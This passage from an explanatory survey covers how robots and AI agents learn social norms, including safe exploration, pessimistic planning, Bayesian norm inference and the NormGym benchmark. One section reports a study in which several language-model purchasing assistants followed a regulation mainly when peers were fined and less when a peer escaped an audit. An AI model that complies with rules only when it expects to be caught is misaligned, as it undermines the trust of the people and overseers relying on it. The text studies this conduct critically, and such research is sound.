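If the threshold is low, a robot that learns by watching will also obey many norms that it wrongly suspects exist. A low threshold also fails to prevent violations if the robot's prior is even lower. In one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, newcomers start by giving every norm a probability of 1 − θ, which is 0.05 if θ is 0.95. A snack robot with that prior and a threshold of 0.1 would roll in front of the television on its first delivery. For norms whose violation would be serious, designers need to set the prior above the threshold and let evidence lower the probability.

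### Expanding from what is safe

A robot can use a threshold to decide when to hold back, but not to find out what else it may do. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best of many actions while avoiding any that score below a safety limit. The scores are unknown beforehand, but the algorithm gets a noisy measurement each time it tries an action.

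Suppose the snack robot wants to learn how loudly to announce the tea. If it is too quiet, nobody hears, and if it is too loud, it drowns out the programme. It can estimate the residents' satisfaction from their reactions, and satisfaction must not fall below 0. With invented numbers, SafeOpt would work like this:

1. The designers supply at least one action that they know is safe, here 50 decibels.
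2. For each volume, the algorithm calculates a range that very probably contains the true satisfaction. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar actions tend to have similar results and every estimate comes with a margin of error.
3. It adds a volume to the safe set only if it can rule out a bad result. It takes the lower end of the range for a volume already in the set and subtracts the most that satisfaction could fall between the two volumes. The result must still be at or above the limit. If satisfaction changes by at most 0.5 points per decibel and the lower end at 50 decibels is 3 points, every volume within 6 decibels qualifies.
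4. Within the safe set, it considers the volumes that might be best and those where a good result would allow it to add new ones. It tries whichever of these it is least certain about and returns to step 2.

If the lower end at 56 decibels is 2 points, the robot may go up to 60 decibels, but if it is only 0.5, the robot may go no further than 57, and the expansion soon stops.

The rule in step 3 is

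lower bound(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ limit

where x is an action in the safe set, x′ is the new one, and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change. If the assumptions hold, Sui and colleagues prove that with a probability the designer chooses, every action the algorithm tries is safe, and it eventually finds one nearly as good as the best it could safely reach. It may never find a better action that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

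One test of SafeOpt used film ratings. The algorithm had to recommend films to a user without picking any that the user had rated below the average for the whole data set. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations, which included *Star Wars* and *Stargate*, were all safe. An algorithm with no safety rule recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer* fourth, and that film fell below the limit. SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations very rarely. But the test replayed existing ratings, so its mistakes affected no one, and taste in films may vary more smoothly than social norms do.

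A robot in a care home also has to get from one action to the next. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend the method to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a new place only if the place is safe and the robot can get there and back without leaving safe ground. They simulated a rover on a map of Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck, and a version that ignored steepness crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

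In this test, Turchetta and colleagues replaced the strict error margins from their proof with a guarantee at each step. A guarantee for the whole journey makes the rover very cautious, because each step beyond known ground uses up some of the permitted chance of failure. A care-home robot would face the same choice between limiting the chance of failure for each action and limiting it for the whole afternoon.

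### Doors and other sudden changes

The assumption that similar actions are similarly safe often fails for norms. A robot that is rightly in the corridor outside a bathroom may intrude on a resident who is undressing if it moves ten centimetres further. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that if safety changes abruptly, no method can keep every visited state safe without prior knowledge.

The method fails when safety changes abruptly between neighbouring positions. Suppose safety is 1 where the robot may go and 0 where it may not, the limit is 0.5, and the possible positions are 10 centimetres apart. If an allowed position lies next to a forbidden one, safety can fall by 1 within 10 centimetres, so L must be at least 10 per metre. To add any neighbouring position to the safe set, the robot needs 1 − 10 × 0.1 to be at least 0.5, but it is 0, so the set never grows, even down an empty corridor.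 If the designers choose a smaller L so that the robot can move, it may roll through the bathroom door. Sui and colleagues also describe a version without L, which relies on the Gaussian process alone. This version could make the same mistake, because a long run of safe positions in the corridor would make the next one look safe.

A better measure of similarity would help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), relies on a related assumption, called local generalization, that an action a mentor chose in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Similarity can depend on any features of the situation, not just physical position. The robot could treat the corridor and the bathroom as far apart because one is public and the other private, and treat the common room differently when the television is on. But somebody has to choose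 the features that separate such cases, and that requires already knowing a good deal about the norms. A practical compromise is to let the safe set grow in small steps within one context, and to require separate evidence, such as a carer's permission, whenever the robot goes through a door or the television comes on.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines exploration as safe if the agent can get back from wherever it goes. Returning to safety is also harder among people. A robot that enters an occupied bathroom can back out in two seconds, but it has still seen the resident inside.

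Plaut and colleagues point to two algorithms whose guarantees require even more. They respect initially unknown safety limits, but only if the agent starts with a plan it knows is safe, somebody resets it periodically, and it can observe how much harm each unsafe step does. Nobody can return a care home to an earlier state, and a robot there can't observe the harm when a resident is too polite to complain.

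### Planning for the worst plausible case

The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keeps a collection of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any history of actions. It assigns each model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95%, which Cohen and Hutter call the agent's level of pessimism. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across those models. This method does not require similar actions to be similarly safe.

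The television example has only two models, "no norm" at 0.7 and "norm" at 0.3. With a pessimism level of 0.6, the first model is probable enough by itself, so the robot crosses. With a level of 0.9, the robot has to include both models, and it goes round because the worst case for crossing is −9 points. It will drop the second model only when the norm's probability falls below 0.1. In this small example, a pessimism level of 0.9 therefore works like a compliance threshold of 0.1, but one that does not change with the benefit of crossing. If crossing were worth 5 points, the expected score at a norm probability of 0.3 would be 2 points, but the pessimistic robot would still go round because it could lose 5.

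Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance. For any such event, there is a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before the event can favour one model over the other. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps this model among those it considers, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if no plan has a higher worst-case value, lets a mentor act in its place.

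The formal bound is

P(the agent is the first to cause the event) ≤ (1 − pessimism) / (k × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and k is the prior of the gloomy model divided by w. Suppose w is 0.01 and k is 0.1. To keep the risk below 5%, the designer needs a pessimism level of at least 0.99995. Cohen and Hutter note that a period in which the mentor chooses every action would raise w and make the requirement less extreme.

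For the snack robot, this would mean not crossing until a carer had taken over and steered it across. If the carer did so only in an emergency, crossing at any other time would still be unprecedented, provided the robot's models could distinguish emergencies from ordinary situations. The agent may still do something more often than its mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which brings a higher reward. In the long run, the agent picks the higher-reward action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Residents may tolerate a carer who cuts across once a day but object to a robot that does it twenty times a day.

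The agent is also a mathematical ideal. The proofs assume that the true model is in the collection, and the calculations are intractable unless the collection is very simple. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, but they cannot say how long this takes.

### When doing nothing breaks a norm

Holding back can be safe at first and stop being safe later, even if the robot never moves. A robot that stays put cannot roll in front of anyone, but if a resident has pressed her call button and somebody must respond within two minutes, staying put becomes a violation when the time runs out.

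The robot should apply the threshold to obligations as well. For an obligation, the benefit in the formula is what the robot saves by not acting. If answering the call takes time worth 2 points and failing to answer carries a penalty of 40, the robot should go whenever the probability of the obligation is above 0.05. If the only quick route crosses in front of the television, it has to compare two possible violations. If the probability is 0.9 for the obligation and 0.3 for the norm against crossing, the expected penalty is 36 points for being late and 3 for crossing, so the robot should cross. If it cannot get there in time by any route, it should alert a carer who can.

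A robot can obey any number of prohibitions at once, but obligations compete for its time. If it acted on every obligation with a probability above 0.1, such as greeting each visitor and straightening every cushion, it would never finish the snack round. The order in which it fulfils obligations also matters. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents fulfil them in the order they arise, so a robot built the same way would finish the snack round it had already begun before going to the resident who rang.

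### Avoidance that confirms itself

When the robot goes round the armchairs, the residents carry on watching. They would do so whether or not there was a norm against crossing, so even after a year of detours, Bayes' rule leaves the norm's probability at 0.3. If there is no norm and the robot makes 20 deliveries a day, it will lose 7,300 points over that year, when it could have found out by asking a question and losing half a point. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof depends on the same lack of evidence. The pessimistic model stays in the agent's set because the agent never does anything that could refute it.

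The robot's caution can also mislead others. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, the learner came to believe in a norm against moving when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Similarly, a second robot that watched the first go round every time might conclude that crossing is forbidden in the home. The first robot might then take the second robot's detours as confirmation.

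SafeOpt avoids part of this problem by deliberately trying actions at the edge of the safe set, even when they don't look best. Sui and colleagues compared it with a variant that used the same safety rule but always picked the safe action with the highest plausible score. The variant sometimes settled on a mediocre action because it skipped low-scoring actions at the edge that would have led to better ones. In the Mars simulation, SafeMDP also explored far less when Turchetta and colleagues removed its preference for actions that could enlarge the safe set.

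This remedy works only if the robot can learn about the doubtful action from safe ones. It learns nothing about crossing by going round, however often it does so. It needs other evidence, which it could get by seeing visitors cross or asking a carer. Designers could have the robot count how often it has obeyed each uncertain norm without new evidence, and seek some once the count reaches a limit.

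### The freezing robot

When a cautious robot's surroundings become complicated enough, as in a crowd, its planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that better predictions alone would not get a robot through a dense crowd. Researchers had blamed the difficulty on poor predictions because, when a robot predicts each person's path separately, its uncertainty grows the further ahead it looks, until people might be almost anywhere. But even if the robot knew exactly where everybody was about to walk, a group coming towards it shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that treats other people's paths as fixed cannot take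 this into account.

Trautman's solution was to predict the movements of the robot and the people around it jointly, so that the robot expects people to adjust to it. He tested it in a busy university dining hall over 488 runs. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, so excessive caution can cause accidents as well as delays.

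Norms can freeze a robot in much the same way. Suppose it is in a doorway and two residents are chatting ahead. It may suspect norms against passing between people in conversation, brushing past somebody from behind, and blocking a doorway. If its confidence in all three is above the threshold, it can neither go on nor stay. Worst-case planning makes this more likely, because the robot plans as if the residents would never step aside.

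People cooperate over norms as well as space. If the robot says "excuse me" and the residents move apart, going between them is probably no longer a violation. But Trautman's experiment measured safety and efficiency, not whether people found the robot rude, and a resident with a walking frame cannot step aside as easily as a student with a tray. If nobody can make room, the robot should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, perhaps backing slowly out of the doorway, or hand control to a person, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does when every plan looks worthless. That person may take some time to arrive if one carer is covering the whole floor at night.

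## Learning by watching how others behave and are corrected

A robot that always goes round the armchairs gets no new evidence from its own behaviour, but carers and visitors cross the same room all day. The robot can watch which way they go and how the residents react. These people aren't giving the robot a demonstration, so it has to work out for itself what reveals a norm.

### When compliance is evidence

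A carer who walks behind the armchairs may be keeping out of the residents' view, or she may be on her way to the window. Her route is evidence of a norm only if she would have been less likely to take it without one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put numbers on this by assuming that people usually, though not always, choose the action that is best for them:

P(action | norm) = exp(Q(action)) / sum of exp(Q) over all available actions

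Q(action) is the reward a person can expect from an action and what follows it if the norm is in force, after subtracting a penalty for breaking the norm. In an invented example, breaking the television norm is as bad for a carer as losing 2 points. How much her detour reveals then depends on what she would have saved by crossing:

| Points saved by crossing | Chance of a detour without the norm | Chance of a detour with the norm | Ratio | Detours needed to raise the norm's probability from 0.3 to 0.95 |
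|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the detour is quicker) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 15 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 3 |

A detour is stronger evidence the more it inconveniences the carer. But the ratio can never exceed about 7.4 here, because carers with a lot to gain by crossing also break the norm more often.

The robot can use this method only if it knows what people want. If it doesn't know that the carer is taking tea to the far chairs, it can't tell that she gave anything up by going round. The calculation also treats each detour as independent. Four detours by one carer may only show that she likes to check the radiator on her way, so detours by four different people are better evidence, provided they aren't copying one another.

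Prohibitions that nobody breaks are hard to learn by watching, but they are easier to learn when everybody is tempted to break them. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, the community that forgot its obligations still passed on a prohibition against eating too many apples, even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Every agent wanted apples, so a newcomer could learn the rule by watching all the others hold back. In the care home, carers walk past residents' letters all day without opening them, but few carers want to read them, so the robot learns little from watching.

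### From candidate rules to beliefs

The learning algorithm has four steps:

1. It lists candidate norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program combined features of the orchard into 68 candidates, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, and left out any that could never apply. Some are sensible, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and some are pointless, such as not moving while facing north. Each starts with a probability of 0.05, so the learner expects three or four of them to be real.
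2. It assumes that everyone shares the same norms. Whatever any agent does therefore counts as evidence about a single set of rules, and the learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes.
3. For each candidate, it calculates how good every available action would be for each of the other agents if that norm were in force. It then uses the formula above to turn these values into probabilities.
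4. It sees what the agents actually do and updates each candidate by Bayes' rule. The learner then repeats steps 3 and 4 at the next moment.

In step 4 the learner updates each norm separately, as if no other norm existed, because 68 candidates can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, too many to evaluate. Step 3 requires the learner to see every agent's position and actions, and to know how the orchard works and that everybody likes apples. A care-home robot would have to guess much of this.

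### Fast learning and invented norms

In the main experiment, the learner joined three experienced agents who followed five of the 68 norms, and watched them for 300 steps. Nobody taught the learner or punished anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeated the experiment 13 times. By the end, the learner's average recall (the share of the real norms it had accepted) was 0.83, but its precision was 0.32, so about a third of the norms it accepted were real. Earlier methods that learn from reward without reasoning about rules had needed millions of steps.

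Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also varied how many norms the experienced agents followed. The last column is a rough estimate worked out from their averages:

| Norms in force | Recall | Precision | False norms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | about 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | about 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | about 11 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | about 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | about 9 |

The learner accepted roughly 9 to 12 false norms regardless of how many real norms there were, which suggests that most of the false ones did not come from misreading real ones. With five norms in force, watching for longer lowered precision from 0.47 after 75 steps to 0.32 after 300, because the learner added false norms faster than real ones.

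Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this over-learning. One cause was that the learner mistook the way the orchard worked for a rule, as when it believed that nobody may move when the river is very dirty. They call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Similarly, if the cleaner mops the common room at night, nobody walks across a wet floor during the day, and the robot might decide that doing so is forbidden. Before it treats the absence of a behaviour as evidence, it should check whether anybody had the chance and a reason to behave that way. Another cause was that many candidate norms overlapped, so some of the false ones closely resembled real ones and probably did little harm.

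How bad over-learning is depends on how many points the robot loses by obeying false norms. A robot that lost 1 point to each of nine false norms on every delivery would lose nearly as much per delivery as it would from a 10-point violation. In practice, most of the false norms would seldom apply. Over-learning could get worse if robots learned from one another. In another of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, three learners started without any shared norms, tried out norms they were unsure of, and watched one another do so. They came to agree on a set of norms, many of them useless, such as not moving while facing east. Three snack robots could likewise end up following norms unknown to the residents.

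The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, probably because it was hard to fulfil. A robot could easily make the same mistake with call buttons. Suppose carers must answer within two minutes, and the robot sees them manage it three times out of ten at night. Without this duty, carers might still happen to arrive in time 20% of the time. If the robot assumes that carers with the duty would succeed 90% of the time, its observations are about 23,000 times more likely without the duty, so it will conclude that the duty doesn't exist. But if it knows that one carer is covering the whole floor and can succeed only 40% of the time, the observations are about equally likely either way, so it should consider effort as well as success. If a carer runs down the corridor and arrives thirty seconds late, that is good evidence for the duty.

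### What a reaction adds

A sanction marks a particular act as wrong, which compliance can't do. In the earlier example, seeing a visitor cross lowered the norm's probability from 0.3 to 0.07. Suppose a resident then calls out that the visitor is in the way. If somebody objects to 80% of crossings when there is a norm and to 2% when there isn't, perhaps because they are in a bad mood, the probability rises to 0.74, which is higher than it was before the visitor crossed.

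A sanction shows that people object to an act, but not which rule it broke. The visitor crossed in front of the television, but she was also carrying a rustling bag, and the news was on. To tell which of these mattered, the robot has to compare cases that differ in one respect. If a carer later crosses during the news without a bag and the residents object again, the bag was probably not the problem. If nobody objects to a crossing during the adverts, the rule may cover only the programmes. The residents' words can settle the question sooner, since "I can't see" suggests a rule about blocking the view and "shh" suggests one about noise.

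Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments, but they note that a sanction can both give evidence that a norm exists and give people a reason to comply. A robot designed to respect norms needs sanctions only as evidence.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues test whether AI agents can use both kinds of evidence, other people's conduct and the sanctions they receive. The benchmark's 50 norms fall into four groups:

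- Twelve concern access, such as which door everyone must leave by.
- Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Sixteen concern coordination, and set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- Eleven concern allocation, such as which seats belong to people in orange shirts.

The newcomer spends its 200 learning steps in a simulated café with several other characters. At each step it can move in one of four directions or wait. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears beside that character for one step. The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal it reaches and loses 20 for each violation, so it never benefits from breaking a norm it has learned. After every step it records its guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

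Li and colleagues then test the newcomer in six new episodes per norm, three in the same café and three in a different building. It can no longer revise its stated belief, and the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success is the percentage of episodes in which it reaches both its goals without a violation:

| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, same layout |
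|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models reached at most 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm. The leading models did only slightly worse in a new layout, which suggests that what they had learned was not tied to one floor plan.

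For the human figure, Li and colleagues counted only the best result on each norm, because they wanted to show that people can solve the tasks. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The figures therefore do not show that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

Li and colleagues also trained simpler agents by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, one of these agents reached all its goals in the café. With penalties for violations and collisions, it reached only 10.7% of them, and its joint success was 8.0%, barely higher than without penalties. It had apparently learned to hold back without learning the norm, since it spent more than half its time waiting and did nothing else in about a fifth of the test episodes.

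### Learning only from one's own mistakes

The language models improved their beliefs most after they were sanctioned themselves. They learned less when someone else was sanctioned, and almost nothing from watching others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of a character from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves, none of which was sanctioned. The model kept its belief until it was sanctioned for a move of its own. In *NormGym*, every violation brings a red cross, so one unsanctioned move should have refuted the belief. Even if the model had thought that only one violation in twenty was noticed, the chance of seeing 173 go unsanctioned would have been about 1 in 7,000.

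Part of this gap may come from how Li and colleagues presented the evidence. When the newcomer was sanctioned, it was informed in text, and its memory recorded the event. When another character was sanctioned, the red cross appeared in the picture for one step, and the newcomer's memory recorded the characters' positions but not the cross. The models may therefore have failed to notice or remember other characters' sanctions, rather than failing to learn from them. This explains less of the case with the 173 moves, since the model received everyone's positions as text. Repeating the experiment with everyone's sanctions recorded in the same way would show how much the format matters.

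Li and colleagues trained a small model on related tasks, which raised its accuracy at judging whether another character's move broke the norm from 53.4% to 79.9%. But when they ran their trained models through the full test with new norms, the best model's joint success rose from zero to only 13.7%, and the models' beliefs still hardly changed after they watched others.

The language models over-learned too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the rules in each model's final beliefs, and it classed 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules as spurious, with no support in the real norm. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out that the queue bent to the left, but it added a spurious rule about which way to leave and others about which areas to avoid.

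In another test, Li and colleagues gave all the other characters a harmless habit, such as pausing after each move, to see whether GPT-5.6 Sol would mistake it for the norm. They used eight norms on which the model had previously scored 100%, and it scored 100% again on six. On one of the other two, a ban on using a certain door, it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing and giving way.

The newcomer cannot ask questions, whereas a new employee who had just been told off would probably ask a colleague why. During the learning phase, the stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, while the models kept breaking norms. Joint success covers only the later test, so it does not reflect those violations.

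### What an unpunished violation means

Real people are less consistent than the red crosses. If a visitor crosses in front of the television and nobody objects, there may be no norm against it, or the residents may be too polite to say anything. Their silence is stronger evidence against a norm if they normally object to most violations. Based on the crossing alone, the norm's probability is 0.07. If residents object to 80% of violations, their silence lowers it to about 0.01. If they object to only 10%, it falls only to about 0.06, and if they are all asleep, it doesn't change.

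The robot can estimate how outspoken the residents are by watching how they react when someone breaks a norm it already knows. For example, if it knows that visitors must not feed the residents' cat and sees three visitors do so without anyone objecting, it should not infer much from the residents' silence about the television. It should also consider who crossed, because residents may accept crossing by a nurse answering an alarm but not by a snack robot.

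A robot needs to distinguish whether a norm exists from whether anyone will be punished for breaking it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) suggests that some language models may not make this distinction. In the study, 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. In the relevant tests, the instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, and suppliers with an environmental certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. Some requests ended with news about another office that had bought from an uncertified supplier.

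Several models complied far more often when that office had been fined. With weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 12% to 80%. News that the office had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant for only two models. Compliance fell by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and by 28 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The models' instructions already mentioned the regulation, so the study shows how peers' experiences change compliance, not how an agent infers an unknown norm. The messages also gave dollar amounts along with the outcomes. The fined office had paid $4,800, twice the fine mentioned in the models' instructions under weak enforcement, and the office that escaped had saved about $2,400. The models may have been responding to these amounts as well as to the example of a peer.

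A snack robot that behaved like Grok would go round the armchairs after hearing a visitor told off for crossing, then start crossing once it saw someone do so without being told off. Sometimes that would be reasonable, because an unpunished crossing can be evidence that nobody minds, but not if the robot was still just as sure of the norm and had only learned that the residents rarely complain. Designers could test for this by letting the robot see someone cross while all the residents are asleep. The crossing itself might make the robot doubt the norm a little, but the lack of a reaction should have no further effect.

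Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents avoid the problem because they subtract the same expected penalty for a violation whether or not anybody notices. A robot designed this way can change its beliefs in response to others' reactions, but it does not plan around the chance of getting caught.

### Children who infer a norm from one act

Young children need much less evidence than these machines. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, found that 11-month-olds already connect conformity with approval. Their pupils showed surprise when others disapproved of and excluded someone who had behaved like everyone else, or approved of and included someone who had behaved differently.

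In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) report that three-year-olds inferred a norm from watching an adult who did nothing, in words or behaviour, to indicate one. The children also enforced these norms when other people broke them, and took them to apply to everyone. Schmidt and colleagues call them "promiscuous normativists". Paulus and Schmidt write in *The early development of the normative mind* that a child may infer a norm just from seeing somebody act intentionally.

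Researchers often study how children enforce rules, because obedience alone doesn't show a child's motive. *The emergence of human prosociality* points out that a child who follows a rule may only be trying to avoid punishment. But if a child objects when a puppet breaks the rule, with nothing to gain from objecting, the child seems to care about the rule itself.

A Bayesian learner could match this speed only if it expected norms almost everywhere. With a ratio of 2.7, as for the carer who gives up 1 point, a single act raises a norm's probability to 0.95 only if that probability started at about 0.87. Such strong expectations may suit children, because much of what adults do deliberately follows some convention, a child loses little by obeying an imaginary rule, and adults readily correct children. The drawback is inferring norms that don't exist, which three-year-olds seem to do often.

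A robot could reasonably copy the children's readiness to comply, at least where complying has little downside. If it sees one carer fold a resident's blanket in a particular way, it can fold blankets that way too. Copying their readiness to enforce norms is riskier. Suppose a justified correction earns 1 point, and telling a visitor off for breaking a norm that does not exist loses 20. The robot should then speak up only if the probability that the norm exists is above about 0.95. With the penalties in the television example, it should start going round the armchairs when that probability is only 0.1.

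## Learning from instruction and demonstration

Carers can also teach the robot on purpose. A carer who doesn't want it to cross in front of the television can tell it the rule, show it the way behind the armchairs, or wait until it sets off across the room and then object. Each method leaves the robot with something to work out:

| Method | Example | What the robot learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
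| Instruction | "Don't go in front of the telly" | Which action is forbidden | Whether the rule holds when the television is off |
| Demonstration | A carer carries a tray behind the armchairs while the robot watches | One acceptable way to do the task | Whether other ways are forbidden, and which features of her route matter |
| Evaluative feedback | "No!" as the robot starts to cross | That this act was wrong here and now | What made it wrong, and what to do instead |

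The intended scope of an instruction can be unclear. If a carer says "don't touch that" about a half-finished jigsaw, the robot should leave the jigsaw alone, but she may have meant every jigsaw, everything on that table, or only this jigsaw until after lunch. A general rule, by contrast, covers cases the carer wasn't thinking of. If she bans the robot from the space in front of the television, she probably doesn't mean to stop it vacuuming there at midnight.

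People are also less reliable about prohibitions than about obligations, even when they only have to recognise them. Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes, each paired with 14 actions. Earlier participants had named seven of the actions as norms for that scene and seven as norms for other scenes. When asked what one is supposed to do, people recognised nearly all the scene's norms and rejected about half of the others. When asked what is forbidden, they recognised fewer of the scene's norms, distinguished them less clearly from the others and took longer.

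### A reprimand with three lessons in it

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati built an early system that learns from several kinds of instruction at once, described in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018). They imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey and that it must not pick the mug up. By giving Casey's ownership as the reason, the speaker has also given it a general rule.

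The system separately stores a set of rules, such as "do not throw away an object that somebody owns", a list of objects that people have told it to handle or leave alone, and the probability that each person owns each object. How certain it is that a rule applies depends on how certain it is of the relevant facts. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of, then the rule forbids throwing the wallet away with a probability of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that probability is above a threshold its user has set.

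It learns rules from three kinds of input:

- **A stated rule.** The system adopts it at once, after narrowing it to fit cases that people have already allowed. Tan and colleagues reason that speakers leave out conditions that the context supplies, so "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it". But a speaker who says "my stuff" rarely means everyone's, so the system doesn't widen the rule.
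- **A forbidden case.** The system starts with a rule that forbids the action on every object. It then adds conditions, such as the owner or the colour, so that the rule still covers the new case but as few allowed cases as possible.
- **An allowed case.** If an existing rule wrongly forbids it, the system cuts out an exception that frees as few forbidden cases as possible.

Suppose carers stop the snack robot from clearing away one resident's red mug and another's black glasses case, but let it clear a red paper cup. A rule against clearing things that belong to somebody fits all three cases, while a rule against clearing red things would wrongly include the cup and leave out the glasses case.

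The system can also reason backwards, from a reprimand to the facts:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a newspaper in the common room belonging to a resident, and its only rule is not to throw away residents' things. It picks up the paper, and a carer tells it not to throw that away. With only that rule, the probability of a prohibition was 0.2, so the probability that a resident owns the paper rises to 1 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. If the robot also had a rule against clearing the activities table, and a 0.5 chance that the paper counted as lying on it, the probability of a prohibition would have been 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the probability of ownership would have risen only to 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33.

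The system assigns far too much confidence to the first answer because it treats its rules as complete, when the carer may have wanted the paper for recycling. Tan and colleagues included a partial safeguard, which they describe as a heuristic. If more than 10% of the rulings people have given conflict with the current rules, the system looks for a new rule. Otherwise, it revises its estimates of who owns what. The same reprimand can therefore lead the robot to update who it thinks owns an object on one day and to learn a new rule on another.

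They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The hidden rules forbade the robot to throw away any owned block, pick up the second person's blocks, or collect red ones. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted whether an action was forbidden, averaged over 100 trials. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%.

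| Share of blocks with a known ruling | Owners certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

The learned rules resembled the real ones only when the robot knew the owners for certain and had rulings for at least half the blocks. With fewer rulings or less certainty about the owners, it tended to find different rules that fit the rulings it had but could fail on new objects.

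In another test, the robot learned while it worked, and a simulated instructor corrected each mistake. When told to throw away everything except what the rules protected, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing. When told to collect everything, it also made 6.3, compared with 8.75. These mistakes include needless refusals, so it is unclear how many owners the robot would have upset. In a separate test of how well the system identified owners, inferring ownership from reprimands did not help, because the instructor had named the owners along with the rulings and left little to infer. Accuracy was 90.4% without this step and 89.7% with it.

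Tan and colleagues also filmed the system on Baxter, a physical robot. When one of them, Xuan, said "No Baxter, that's mine!" as it was about to discard a red object, the robot correctly inferred that Xuan owned the other red objects and left them alone too. It later refused when Jake, a second user, told it to throw one away, but obeyed once Jake claimed to be the sole owner. The film shows that the method can run on a real robot, but not how often it works. It also shows a weakness, since a robot that accepts the latest claim would let one resident have another's photographs thrown out by claiming to own them.

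### Finding a limit in a demonstration

A demonstration may involve no words at all, so the robot has to work out what would make the demonstrator's behaviour sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function and the robot searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way, and searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores well. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, write the reward of a situation s as a weighted sum:

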